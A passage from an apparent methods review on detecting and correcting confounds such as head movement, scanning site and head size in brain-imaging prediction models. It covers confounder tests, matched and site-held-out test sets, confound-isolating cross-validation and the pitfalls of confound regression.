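Model predictions often break these conditions. For example, regularisation can make the relationship between predictions and true values nonlinear. Suppose predicted age levels off among the youngest and oldest people, and a confound levels off at the same ages. Straight lines fitted to the two variables against true age will then be too high or too low at the same ages, so the residuals will correlate even if the model does not use the confound.

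The partial Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of the original values. Ranks straighten a steadily rising curve when there is little scatter around it, but not necessarily when there is a lot, so using them may not be enough to deal with curves, although many researchers assume it is. Spisak tested the method on simulated datasets of 1,000 people in which the model never used the confound. It produced too many false alarms when the errors were only slightly non-normal and when the relationships were S-shaped. A conditional permutation that assumed a straight line in step 1 also failed with S-shaped relationships, so Spisak fits a flexible curve instead.

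No test can avoid assumptions. Spisak cites a theorem by Shah and Peters showing that a test of conditional independence can't both control false alarms for every possible distribution and have useful power. The partial confounder test makes assumptions about the confound and the target, which a researcher can plot and check, but none about the predictions. It gave too many false alarms only when the data were extremely skewed. Average head movement can be very skewed because a few people move a lot, so Spisak transformed it to a normal distribution before testing.

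### How many people the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a bias that is really there. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, a preprint of the same work, gives the power of the partial test in simulations with 16 combinations of model accuracy and confound–target association. The table shows the range across them, using the usual threshold of p < 0.05:

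| People tested | Confound contributes about 4% of the variance in predictions | About 12% | About 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7–44% | 38–84% | 82–99% |
| 100 | 17–54% | 75–98% | 96–100% |
| 500 | 84–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 people, the test usually misses a 4% contribution from the confound, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the model is free of it. Power tended to be lowest for models whose predictions followed the target closely. When the relationships were linear and the errors normal, the test was about as powerful as an ordinary partial correlation, so there is little disadvantage to using it.

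Large samples have the opposite problem, because a trivial bias can be significant. The p-value therefore needs an effect size beside it. mlconfound's *Quickstart* shows a convenient one, using two simulated models of 1,000 people:

| Simulated model | Real R² between predictions and confound | Middle 90% of shuffled values | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the confound | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.059 | 0.76 |
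| Uses the confound slightly | 0.068 | 0.027 to 0.065 | 0.027 |

In the biased model, the median shuffled value was 0.044. The predictions therefore shared about 2.4 percentage points more variance with the confound than the target could explain. The bias is statistically significant but small, and many users could tolerate it. A team can decide in advance how much bias is acceptable, then use simulations like Spisak's to work out how many people it needs to detect that amount.

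### Fluid intelligence and the date of the scan

Spisak applied the partial test to a model of fluid intelligence that used data from the Human Connectome Project, an American study of healthy adults. The model predicted 999 people's scores from their functional connectivity, with an R² of 0.095. The possible confounds were age group and acquisition batch (the phase of the project in which a person was scanned). For comparison, the table also includes Spisak's model of autism, discussed below. The last column multiplies R² values as in the earlier formula.

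| Target and confound | Confound's R² with the target | Confound's R² with the predictions | Rough expectation if the model ignored the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, acquisition batch | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| Fluid intelligence, age group | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| Autism, head movement | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.004 |

The expectations for batch and centre are somewhat too low, because a variable with many categories shares some variance with any set of predictions by chance. But the partial test accounts for this, and it was significant in all four cases (p < 0.0001).

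Acquisition batch explained more than twice as much of the variation in predicted intelligence as in actual intelligence. People scanned later in the project got higher predictions. Spisak suggests that the project may have attracted different volunteers as it became better known. Few researchers would think to check the scan date in a study with such standardised methods.

The test treats participants as independent, but the Human Connectome Project includes many siblings, who resemble each other in both their brains and their scores. This could make the p-values too low, but it seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

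Spisak then tried two corrections. Confound regression is the same kind of subtraction as in the grip-strength study, and ComBat is a method for removing differences between sites or batches. Neither corrected model showed significant bias from batch or age. Accuracy also improved, to an R² between 0.114 and 0.122, so the confounds weren't needed to predict intelligence.

After ComBat adjustment for age, the predictions still correlated significantly with age group (p = 0.048), but the partial test was not significant (p = 0.16). A researcher who looked only at the plain correlation might have rejected the model, even though its remaining link with age was compatible with the link between age and intelligence.

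A p-value close to 1 is also a reason to check whether the confound correction used data from the test set. After confound regression for batch, the partial test gave p = 1.0, meaning virtually every shuffled copy of batch followed the predictions at least as closely as the real batch did. A model that merely ignored batch would usually give a less extreme value.

### Autism, head movement and a result that changed

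Spisak's autism model used the functional connectivity of 866 people from ABIDE and had an AUC of 0.71. It gave people who moved more a higher predicted probability of autism, even after accounting for their true diagnosis. It was also badly miscalibrated for some centres. Depending on the cut-off, it might have classified everyone scanned at Carnegie Mellon University as not autistic.

Abraham and colleagues found earlier that movement alone predicted autism no better than chance in ABIDE. In Spisak's sample, movement explained only 2.8% of the variation in diagnosis, too little to classify people well, but it explained 11.1% of the variation in the model's predictions. A chance-level result from a movement-only baseline would not have revealed this.

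Confound regression for movement reduced the predictions' R² with movement to 0.002, and the partial test was no longer significant (p = 0.51). The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.69. Movement had therefore affected who got a high score but contributed little to the accuracy. Correcting for imaging centre raised the AUC to 0.75. ComBat left a significant bias (p = 0.009), but confound regression did not.

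The 2021 preprint reported a very different result for movement. Confound regression raised the predictions' R² with movement from 0.111 to 0.359 and reversed the direction of the relationship. The R² with diagnosis dropped to 0.02. The partial test was significant (p < 0.0001) and the full test was not (p = 0.1), as with the blur-driven model. Spisak suggested at the time that regression had removed real signs of autism along with the movement.

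The published version replaced 0.359 with 0.002. All four confound regression results changed between the two versions, while the ComBat results stayed the same, so the change probably came from how Spisak carried out the regression. That makes 0.359 poor evidence that confound regression worsens movement bias. It does show why a team should rerun the tests after any correction, because one that goes wrong can leave a model more dependent on the confound than before. Even a correctly applied regression can leave traces of the confound in the brain measurements.

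The preprint also reported the full test for every model. Every model except the movement-regressed one gave p < 0.0001, including the uncorrected ones that were clearly biased. This supports Spisak's view that the full test is of limited use for a model that already predicts reasonably well.

### Head size in diffusion MRI

Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through white matter, which lets software trace the likely paths of nerve fibres between brain regions. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* used these connections to predict traits such as intelligence, strength and personality in the Human Connectome Project, then applied both tests with total intracranial volume (TIV) as the confound. As mentioned earlier, TIV partly biased most of the predictions but fully explained none.

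The predictions followed head size even though the researchers had already divided the number of fibre paths between two regions by the size of those regions. This was meant to prevent larger regions from appearing better connected.

The reassuring half of the result, from the full test, is weaker. The paper states that the model was "trained and tested on the entire sample size". If some predictions were for people in the training data, the model could have partly memorised their true values. Its predictions would then correlate with the target among people with equal head sizes, and the full test would be significant even if the model had learned nothing that applied to new people. The tests need predictions from cross-validation or a separate sample.

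The researchers describe the analysis as an initial one. It covers only TIV, so sex may still explain some of the predictions. Sex affects both head size and strength, so a model that distinguished men from women could appear biased by TIV and still predict strength beyond what TIV explains.

### Testing several confounds together

mlconfound takes one confound at a time. Testing confounds separately can show that the predictions follow movement, but it can't show that movement is responsible. If people move more at some sites, a model that recognises the site will produce predictions that follow movement too. Repeating the test within each large site is a simple way to check.

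The full test can be more misleading. Suppose a model's predictions combine only age and TIV, both of which help to predict the target. The predictions are still related to the target among people of the same age, because of TIV, and among people with the same TIV, because of age. The model would therefore pass the full test for each confound, even though it predicts nothing beyond what age and TIV together predict.

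Dinga and colleagues' method avoids this because its regressions can include all the confounds at once. Arold, Bernardoni and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa*, used it to check classifiers that distinguished girls and women with anorexia from healthy ones by brain structure. They had already subtracted the linear effects of age from the brain measurements and the effects of TIV from the volumes, but wanted to know whether these confounds still explained the results.

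The classifier had an AUC of 0.90 for underweight patients, 0.64 for patients who had regained some weight, and 0.56 for people who had recovered long before, which was not significantly better than chance. In both groups of current patients, the predictions explained significant deviance beyond age and TIV together.

Arold and colleagues then added body mass index (BMI) to the confounds for the patients who had regained some weight, to test whether the brain differences reflected more than current weight. BMI would be a strange confound for a model that only had to detect anorexia, because low weight is part of the illness. The part unique to the model shrank but remained significant, which suggests that the brain differences did reflect more than current weight.

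A researcher who prefers Spisak's partial test can combine the confounds into a single score. In one half of the sample, the researcher predicts ŷ from the target and all the confounds, then keeps only the weights for the confounds. Applying those weights to the confounds in the other half gives each person there a score, which serves as c in the test. The split is needed because a score fitted to the same predictions it is tested on would follow them partly by chance, but it leaves only half the sample for the test.

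Otherwise the researcher can test each confound and correct for the number of tests, which requires enough permutations. If none of 1,000 shuffled copies matches the real R², the calculated p-value is zero, which some corrections can't handle. The researcher can follow mlconfound's guidance and instead use the upper limit of the p-value's 95% confidence interval, which is about 0.004 here. A strict correction for 20 confounds requires a p-value below 0.0025, so even the strongest possible result would fail. With 10,000 permutations the upper limit is about 0.0004, which is low enough.

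## Testing on people in whom confound and target are unrelated

The partial and full confounder tests use the predictions for everyone and adjust for the confound statistically. A researcher can also choose a test group in which the confound and the target are unrelated, and measure the model's accuracy on that group. The confound doesn't help predict the target there, so a model that still beats chance must be using something else.

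In the imaginary sample, 50 of the 100 patients and 10 of the 100 volunteers moved. A balanced test set might contain 20 patients and 20 volunteers, including six from each group who moved. The table gives the expected accuracy of the three imaginary models on that set, and on a set with equal numbers of patients and volunteers who all kept still.

| Model | All 200 people | Balanced test set | Only people who kept still |
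|---|---|---|---|
| Blur-driven | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Movement-blind | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 80.5% | 67.5% | 75% |

The blur-driven model drops to chance in both sets. The mixed model does worse in the balanced set than among people who kept still, because it labels every volunteer who moved as a patient. Balancing a confound leaves it in the data, where it causes mistakes, whereas excluding the people who moved removes it.

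### Keeping only good scans

Dropping bad scans is the easiest option. If a model relies on blur, its accuracy should fall as the quality cut-off gets stricter. The researcher can recalculate accuracy on the best 75%, 50% and 25% of test scans, then do the same for random subsets of equal size with the same mix of patients and volunteers. The mix matters because, in the imaginary sample, dropping everyone who moved leaves 50 patients and 90 volunteers, and a model that labels everyone healthy is then right 64% of the time.

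A cut-off weakens the link between quality and target but may not remove it. Gilmore and colleagues still found brain measurements that varied with image quality among scans that had passed inspection. The researcher should therefore check whether quality differs between the groups in the remaining scans.

Hoffstaedter, Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of MRI Image Quality on Statistical and Predictive Analysis*, compared good and bad scans from three public datasets of healthy adults. For each subset, they took equal numbers of men and women from each age band, choosing the scans with the best CAT12 quality ratings, the scans with the worst ratings, or scans at random. They trained a logistic regression on each subset to predict sex from grey matter volume, after subtracting the linear effect of TIV.

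With ten narrow age bands, which kept 760 people (39% of the data), the AUC in one dataset rose from 0.64 for the worst scans to 0.71 for the best. In the other two datasets, the AUC was about the same for every subset, at 0.77 and 0.74. Poor image quality therefore wasn't helping these models predict sex.

This result is only mildly reassuring. The average ratings of the best and worst subsets differed by 0.3 to 0.4 of a grade, which is less than light movement adds. Dahnke and colleagues had also found no significant difference in quality between men and women, so a model was unlikely to be able to infer sex from image quality, although it could easily infer age or an ADHD diagnosis. The team also trained a new model on each subset, so the results don't show how one fixed model's predictions change as the scans improve.

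Quality had a much larger effect on ordinary group comparisons. Of 3,747 grey matter measurements, 14 differed significantly between men and women in the worst scans and 219 in the best. Using three wide age bands kept about 1,090 people, and the numbers rose to 299 and 731. But these larger subsets overlap heavily. One dataset had 494 people and each subset kept 336 of them, so the best and worst subsets share at least 178.

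### Comparing people with similar head sizes

Sex classification is the clearest test case for head size, because TIV alone predicts sex so well. In 3,298 German adults, Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023, *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*) found that the rule "anyone with a TIV below 1,530 ml is a woman" was right 82.2% of the time. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues found that TIV alone predicted sex with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as the raw grey matter volumes of 116 brain regions.

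Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 sex classification studies in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling* and found accuracies of up to 98.06% for structural scans. Only a minority of the high-accuracy studies explicitly corrected for total intracranial volume (TIV) or tested the model on other scanners. Sapuan and colleagues suspect that many of the models detect physical size instead of differences in anatomy.

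A quick way to check an existing model is to split the test set by head size. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, trained a neural network on images that kept their original size. It was 87% accurate overall. The team then divided 210 test people into three equal groups by TIV:

| TIV | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly | Average of the two |
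|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032–1,443 ml | 98.4% | 33.3% | 65.8% |
| 1,447–1,597 ml | 87.2% | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| 1,599–1,935 ml | 30.0% | 98.3% | 64.2% |

The network classified most men with small heads as women and most women with large heads as men. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this, because it was between 85% and 89% in every group. Nearly everyone in the group with the smallest heads was a woman, so a model could score well there by classifying everyone as a woman. The averages in the last column give both sexes equal weight.

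The percentages for small-headed men and large-headed women are rough, since each comes from only about ten people. The middle group spans 150 ml, so the men in it could still have larger heads than the women, and head size could account for part of its 83.9%.

### Matching pairs

Pairing people one by one gives a closer match. Wiersch and colleagues pooled ten datasets and paired each woman with a man from the same site who was within one year of her age and 3% of her TIV. They set aside 322 of the 1,614 people in these pairs for testing. For comparison, they built a second sample of the same size, matching pairs only on site and age so that head sizes followed their ordinary distribution.

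Ebel and colleagues matched groups instead of individuals. They sorted people into 10 ml bands of TIV and, within each band, randomly dropped members of the more numerous sex until there were equal numbers of men and women. This left 1,166 of the 3,298 people. The table gives the accuracy of both teams' models on people outside the training data. The figures from Ebel and colleagues are for logistic regression.

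| Study | Training data | Tested on ordinary head sizes | Tested on matched head sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiersch and colleagues | Ordinary head sizes | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Wiersch and colleagues | Matched head sizes | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Ebel and colleagues | Ordinary, full sample | 95.8% | – |
| Ebel and colleagues | Ordinary, random 1,166 people | 92.2% | – |
| Ebel and colleagues | Matched, 1,166 people | – | 92.7% |

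The accuracy of the classifier that Wiersch and colleagues trained on ordinary head sizes fell by almost 18 points. This can't be mainly because small-headed men and large-headed women are hard to classify, since the classifier trained on matched pairs got 92.6% of the same people right.

A matched test set therefore measures how well a particular model performs, not how much information the scans contain. Someone who saw only the 79.2% would underestimate how well brain structure distinguishes men from women of the same head size. Measuring the information in the scans requires retraining on matched people too.

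Every matching study should copy a control that Ebel and colleagues used, which was to also train on a random 1,166 people without any matching. Accuracy was 95.8% with the full sample, 92.7% after matching on head size and 92.2% with the random subset, so the smaller training set was enough to explain the whole drop. Their neural network showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 91.4%, 88.1% and 87.3% in the same order.

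The predictions of the model trained on everyone were still related to head size. Among people of the same sex, it tended to rate those with larger heads as less likely to be female, with correlations of −0.35 in women and −0.31 in men. For the model trained on matched people, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.16, a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Both teams found that models could pick up head size even after the images had been scaled or standardised in ways that should have reduced its influence.

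The two studies partly address the review's suspicion. Models trained on ordinary samples do use head size, but men and women with heads of the same size can still be told apart about 92% of the time. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues reached only about 60% accuracy after statistically adjusting for total intracranial volume (TIV). They used 116 regional volumes instead of tens of thousands of voxels, so part of the gap may come from their coarser measurements.

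Researchers can match on several variables at once. *Longitudinal development of sex differences in the limbic system* matched 1,132 people aged 8 to 22 on estimated TIV, age and the Euler number, and also regressed TIV out of the brain measurements. The sex classifier had an AUC of 0.82, which neither head size nor the image faults that the Euler number detects can easily explain.

### Holding out whole sites

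A category such as the scanning site has no scale on which to match people. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend keeping every site entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that recognising a scanner doesn't help the model. For the same reason, repeated scans of one person should all go on the same side of the split. Holding out sites takes more computation than matching an existing test set, because the researcher has to train a new model each time a site is held out.

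Accuracy at sites left out of training often falls for reasons unrelated to confounding, such as differences in image contrast between scanners. If accuracy does not fall, as when Abraham and colleagues held out sites in their autism study, the researcher can rule out that the model succeeded by recognizing individual sites.

Holding out sites doesn't rule out confounds that behave the same way everywhere. If patients move more than volunteers at all 17 sites, a model can learn to associate blur with patients at 16 of them and use that association at the last. Differences in the proportion of patients at each site can also inflate accuracy. Suppose a model has learned that noisy scans come from patients, and the held-out sites include a noisy one with mostly patients and a quiet one with mostly volunteers. Pooling their results would make the model look accurate even if it couldn't distinguish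 patients from volunteers within either site. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that the data may need resampling to remove such associations between confound and target. Calculating accuracy separately within each site also helps.

### Confound-isolating cross-validation

Matching pairs works well for a yes-or-no target, but there are no two groups to match when the target is a number such as age. Chyzhyk and colleagues developed confound-isolating cross-validation for this situation. It starts with everyone and discards people until the target and confound are unrelated in those who remain:

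1. Estimate how common each combination of target and confound is, p(y, c), and how common each value is separately, p(y) and p(c). A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bell curve over each person's values and adding the curves together.
2. For each person, calculate the ratio w = p(y, c) / [p(y) × p(c)].
3. Discard four people at random, with a higher chance of discarding those with a high w.
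4. Repeat the first three steps on the people who remain, until one-fifth of the original sample is left.
5. Test on this fifth and train on everyone else.
6. Start again with new random numbers to get another test set. Chyzhyk and colleagues used ten.

If the target and confound were unrelated, w would be 1 for everyone. A value above 1 means that the person's combination of target and confound is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. In the imaginary sample, w is 1.67 for patients who moved and 0.33 for volunteers who moved, so the procedure is five times as likely to discard a given patient who moved as a given volunteer who moved. It removes four people at a time only because this is faster than removing one.

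In CamCAN, fluid intelligence and age correlated at −0.67 among 608 people. The correlation was −0.17 after half of them were removed, and close to zero in the final fifth, though the paper reports that last value as both −0.07 and −0.007. In the same dataset, the link between age and movement had disappeared by the time about 300 people were left, so a researcher who needs a larger test set may be able to stop removing people earlier.

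The procedure can fail if the target and confound are too closely related. Only a few people then have unusual combinations, such as old age with a high score, and every test set ends up with the same people, so ten rounds of testing would amount to one. To check for this, the researcher calculates the average proportion of people that two test sets have in common. This proportion would be 0.20 if each test set were a random fifth of the sample, and 1 if the sets were identical. Chyzhyk and colleagues got 0.27 for age in UK Biobank, 0.30 for age in CamCAN and 0.36 for fluid intelligence, where the confound was strongest.

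Running the confound-only baseline on each test set is also worthwhile. If that baseline still beats chance, the procedure hasn't fully separated the confound from the target.

### Three simulated cases

Chyzhyk and colleagues tested five procedures on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Each simulated person had 100 brain measurements, and the samples contained 100 or 1,000 people. In the formulas, y, c₀ and X₀ are independent random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

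| Case | Confound | Brain measurements | Do they contain information beyond the confound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct link | c = y + c₀ | X = X₀ + c | No |
| Direct link | c = y + c₀ | X = X₀ + y + c | Yes |
| Direct link, weak confound | c = 0.5y + c₀ | X = X₀ + y + c₀ | Yes |

Confound-isolating cross-validation was correct in all three cases. When there is no direct link, the model can only learn to estimate the confound c, which doesn't help it predict the target y in a test set where c and y are unrelated. When there is a direct link, part of what the model learned still helps predict y in that test set.

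Two of the other procedures subtract the confound's effect from the brain measurements. Estimating that effect from the training data alone also led to correct conclusions, although the model kept a slight, non-significant ability to predict when there was no direct link. Estimating it from the training and test data together removed too much, eliminating the model's accuracy even when there was a direct link.

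The fifth procedure was a confound-only baseline, and the formulas show why Chyzhyk and colleagues distrust it. The confound, c = y + c₀, is the same in the first two cases, so the baseline predicts the target equally well in both, yet the brain measurements add nothing in one case and a good deal in the other. When the confound is weak, the baseline predicts poorly, but the confound's noise, c₀, still affects every brain measurement.

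### Five procedures on real scans

The same team then applied all five procedures to its models of age and fluid intelligence. The confound was head movement for age, and age for fluid intelligence. Each cell shows the mean absolute error, followed by the chance level, which is the error with shuffled targets.

| Procedure | CamCAN, age (years) | CamCAN, fluid intelligence (points) | UK Biobank, age (years) |
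|---|---|---|---|
| Brain model, no correction | 6.17 vs. 16.00 | 4.10 vs. 6.05 | 4.82 vs. 6.95 |
| Confound subtracted from training and test data together | 6.76 vs. 16.24 | 4.08 vs. 5.70 | 4.95 vs. 6.92 |
| Confound subtracted using training data only | 9.30 vs. 15.79 | 5.59 vs. 6.04 | 8.23 vs. 7.12 |
| Confound-isolating cross-validation | 6.49 vs. 15.21 | 4.31 vs. 4.60 | 5.08 vs. 7.26 |
| Confound alone | 13.74 vs. 15.22 | 4.03 vs. 5.70 | 6.24 vs. 6.29 |

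Each error should be compared with the chance level in the same test set. For fluid intelligence, the brain model's advantage over chance shrank from 1.95 points to 0.29 (p = 0.06) in the isolated test sets. Its error rose only from 4.10 to 4.31 points, but the chance level fell from 6.05 to 4.60. The chance level probably fell because the procedure mostly discards young people with high scores and older people with low ones. The remaining scores are closer together, so even a model with no predictive power makes smaller errors.

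Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age accounts for all of the model's ability to predict fluid intelligence in CamCAN, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Each test set had only about 120 people, and a p-value of 0.06 leaves room for a small contribution from something else. It is safer to conclude that age accounts for most of the accuracy and possibly all of it.

Age in UK Biobank gave the opposite result. The model's advantage over chance was 2.13 years in ordinary test sets and 2.18 years in isolated ones. Movement alone predicted age no better than chance, so both the baseline and the isolated test sets indicate that movement doesn't explain the model's accuracy. In CamCAN, where movement and age are more closely related, the advantage fell slightly, from 9.83 to 8.72 years.

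Subtracting the confound would have led to a very different conclusion in UK Biobank. It gave an error of 8.23 years, worse than chance, which would suggest that the model couldn't predict age without movement. Chyzhyk and colleagues attribute this error to the removal of variation that movement shares with age. That explanation seems incomplete, because movement predicts age so poorly in this sample that the two can't share much variation.

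Subtracting the confound from the training and test data together barely changed any of the errors. The result for fluid intelligence was still significant (p < 0.001), which Chyzhyk and colleagues consider probably spurious.

They still consider subtraction useful for interpreting the model's weights, or when the confound comes from the measurement process, such as a difference between scanners. Isolated test sets are better suited to a clinical test because they show whether the model provides information beyond movement, without preventing it from using movement.

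### What a balanced test set costs

Matching discards many people. In Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2019), *Sex differences in gray matter volume*, pairing men and women whose TIVs differed by no more than 10 ml left 148 of 356 participants. The paper calls matching the "only undisputed method to completely remove head-size variation", but warns that it narrows the range of head sizes and makes real differences easier to miss. A looser tolerance keeps more people but leaves a larger difference in head size. Wiersch and colleagues allowed a difference of 3%, which is 45 ml for a TIV of 1,500 ml.

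Smaller test sets give less certain results. An accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either way with 400 people, but about 9 points with 80. A large dataset may not help much. Chyzhyk and colleagues also predicted the incomes of 8,556 UK Biobank participants from social and mental health data, with education as the confound. The standard deviation of the error across test sets was 0.014 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.130 with isolated test sets. The average error was 0.85, against 0.94 by chance, but with that much variation the difference was far from significant.

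Drawing more test sets doesn't fully solve this, because every balanced test set has to depend on the same few unusual people, such as the 10 volunteers who moved in the imaginary sample.

Confound-isolating cross-validation uses everyone, because the people it leaves out of the test set go into the training data. But they are mostly people who fit the association between target and confound. Taking a balanced test set of 40 from the imaginary sample leaves 80 patients for training, 44 of whom moved, and 80 volunteers, 4 of whom moved. The rule "anyone who moved is a patient" is then right 75% of the time in the training data, up from 70% in the full sample. Using the confound therefore improves the model's predictions in training more than it would in ordinary cross-validation, so the test result may be pessimistic.

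The test population is also unlike the people any clinic sees, because men and women matched on TIV are mostly men with fairly small heads and women with fairly large ones. Models trained on such people may do worse elsewhere. Ebel and colleagues tested their models on 399 young American adults with ordinary head sizes. The model trained on matched people was 84.7% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the one trained on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy in a balanced test set shows whether a model has information beyond the confound, but it doesn't predict accuracy in practice.

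Testing is harder with several confounds at once. Each additional confound leaves fewer possible matches, and estimating how a target relates to four or five confounds jointly takes far more data than estimating how it relates to one. Chyzhyk and colleagues advise isolating the most influential confound.

Matching people on some variables can unbalance the ones left out. Suppose patients move more than volunteers, older people move more than younger people, and a team matches the two groups on movement. The patients who kept still enough to find a match will tend to be young, while the volunteers who moved enough to match a patient will tend to be old. Even if the groups were the same age before matching, they now differ in age, and a model that detects age will appear to detect the illness. Wiersch and colleagues avoided some of this by pairing people within the same site and age range.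 After any matching, the team should compare the groups again on every confound it measured, including those that were balanced at the start.

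## Removing the confounds and measuring what accuracy remains

Balancing a test set can mean discarding more than half of a study's participants. Researchers who can't lose that many often keep everyone, subtract the confounds from the brain measurements, retrain the model and see how accurate it still is. This method, called confound regression, reduced the correlation in Komeyer and colleagues' grip-strength study from 0.64 to 0.08. It takes a few lines of code, but the remaining accuracy can be too low, too high or even below chance for reasons unrelated to the brain.

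### How confound regression works

The researcher repeats these steps in every round of cross-validation:

1. In the training data, fit a linear regression that predicts each brain measurement from the confounds.
2. Subtract the predicted part from each training person's measurements.
3. Use the same weights to subtract the predicted part from each test person's measurements.
4. Train the model on the cleaned training data and test it on the cleaned test data.

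In symbols:

w = (C_trainᵀ C_train)⁻¹ C_trainᵀ X_train

X_train,clean = X_train − C_train w

X_test,clean = X_test − C_test w

X has a row for each person and a column for each brain measurement. C has the same rows, with a column for each confound and a column of ones for the intercept. Suppose the regression fitted to the training data predicts a hippocampal volume of 1 ml + 0.002 × TIV. A test person with a TIV of 1,600 ml has a predicted volume of 4.2 ml, so a measured volume of 4.5 ml becomes +0.3 ml. For a confound with two values, such as sex, the regression subtracts each group's average.

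Some researchers estimate w once, from the whole dataset, before cross-validation. Data from the test participants then affects the weights, which causes a problem described below.

Other studies adjust the target, as when *Prediction of cognitive performance differences in older age from multimodal neuroimaging data* regressed estimated TIV out of people's cognitive scores. The model then predicts how far someone's score is above or below the usual score for their head size. But the brain measurements still contain head size, so a flexible model can use any curved relationship between head size and scores that the regression missed.

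Dividing each regional volume by total intracranial volume (TIV) is not an adequate substitute for regressing TIV out. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues found that after division, TIV still explained up to 25% of the variation in a region's volume, and models could still predict sex with more than 80% accuracy. Regression removed the linear relationship with TIV, as did dividing by TIV raised to a power estimated separately for each region.

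Adding the confounds to the model as extra inputs doesn't control for them either. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte point out in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that accuracy is a single number, so it can't show which inputs produced it.

### Predicting gender with brain size removed

Snoek and colleagues compared three ways to correct for a confound, brain size, using scans of 122 women and 95 men. They estimated brain size by counting the voxels that contained grey or white matter. Their models predicted gender from grey matter volume at 412,473 voxels, and separately from a measure of white matter structure at 128,340 voxels. They scored the models with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and had a chance level of 0.5 in this task. Models given only brain size scored 0.81 when they estimated it from grey matter and 0.78 from white matter.

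| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropping people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated | Often as good as the uncorrected model, or better |
| Regression with weights from the whole dataset | Below chance for all the white matter models and some of the grey matter models |
| Regression with weights from the training folds | Worse than the uncorrected model, but always above chance |

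They concluded that only the last method controls for confounds appropriately.

Snoek and colleagues use the term counterbalancing for dropping people to remove a confound, and their objection to it also applies to matched test sets. Counterbalancing left 117 people for the grey matter models and 131 for the white matter models. Having fewer people and no helpful confound should have lowered the scores. Snoek and colleagues attribute the high scores to the fact that the procedure tends to drop people who are hard to classify. In a simulated dataset that they picked because it showed the effect clearly, the score rose from 0.589 to 0.801 after counterbalancing. The model had misclassified 75% of the people the procedure dropped and 20% of those it kept.

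The higher score could be real despite that pattern. Suppose the Alzheimer's patients in a sample have larger heads than the volunteers, which hides some of the shrinkage in their hippocampi. Matching on head size would drop many large-headed patients, whom the model had misclassified, and the model really would work better among the people left. In Ebel and colleagues' control, matching also had almost no advantage over a random sample of the same size.

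*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* recommends a version of counterbalancing that keeps everyone and repeats people from the rarer combinations of confound and target until the two are unrelated. The copies add no new information, and all copies of a person must stay in the same fold.

### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Regressing out a confound over the whole dataset can push accuracy well below the 50% expected from a model with no information. In a dataset of 100 patients and 100 volunteers where the confound matches diagnosis perfectly, the regression gives both groups an average of exactly zero on every measurement. If the 80 patients in the training set happen to average +0.1 on a measurement, the 20 in the test set must average −0.4. If the training volunteers average −0.1, the test volunteers must average +0.4. The model learns that high values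 indicate a patient, but in the test set they indicate a volunteer.

When Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 meaningless measurements and a confound identical to the target, regressing the confound out of the whole dataset reduced accuracy to 0%. When they estimated the regression weights from the training folds instead, accuracy stayed at chance however strong the confound was. Real confounds match the target less closely, so the effect of whole-dataset regression is weaker, but it accumulates over many measurements. It caused no problem in another simulation with only five measurements, but brain models usually have hundreds or thousands, which makes them more vulnerable.

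Snoek and colleagues expect the same bias when researchers adjust a numerical target over the whole dataset. They suggest this bias may explain why one study failed to predict personality from functional MRI.

Estimating the weights from the training data doesn't always give the more believable result. In Chyzhyk and colleagues' UK Biobank analysis, doing so made age predictions worse than chance.

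More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, compared whole-dataset and training-fold regression by checking their accuracy estimates against results in a separate group of people. They predicted sex from the resting-state functional MRI of 377 young adults, with brain size and age as confounds. Without correction, the AUC was 0.84 using a measure of how closely neighbouring voxels' signals match, and 0.87 using functional connectivity. Both corrections reduced accuracy, and the whole-dataset version brought it close to chance. Accuracy in 54 new people from the same project was closer to the training-fold estimate. This supports Snoek and colleagues, although 54 people is a small group.

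More and colleagues also tried their models on 484 people aged 6 to 85 from a different scanner, where the original weights might not apply. Pooling both datasets to estimate new weights gave the best result for the neighbouring-voxel measure and the worst for connectivity. The first result is suspect because the cleaned measurements still correlated with brain size in both datasets. How to remove confounds from a new scanner's data is still an open question.

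### Information that survives the subtraction

More and colleagues tried to predict brain size from all the measurements together in their cleaned training data, and could not. For training-fold regression, this check was certain to pass, because the residuals of a linear regression, and any weighted sum of them, are always uncorrelated with the confound in the data used to fit the regression. An informative check would use a non-linear model and people who were not in the training data.

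Linear regression removes only the straight-line relationship between a confound and the average of each measurement. Dinga and colleagues showed that machine learning models can still learn the confound information that remains.

In the first, movement changes the spread of a measurement but not its average. After regression, everyone who kept still has a residual cortical thickness between −0.1 and +0.1 mm. Half of those who moved have a residual of +0.3 mm and half have −0.3 mm. Both groups average zero, but the rule "anyone more than 0.2 mm from zero moved" identifies everyone who moved. In the imaginary sample of 100 patients and 100 volunteers, knowing who moved is enough to diagnose 70% of people correctly.

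In the second, movement changes how two regions relate to each other:

| | Half of the group | Other half |
|---|---|---|
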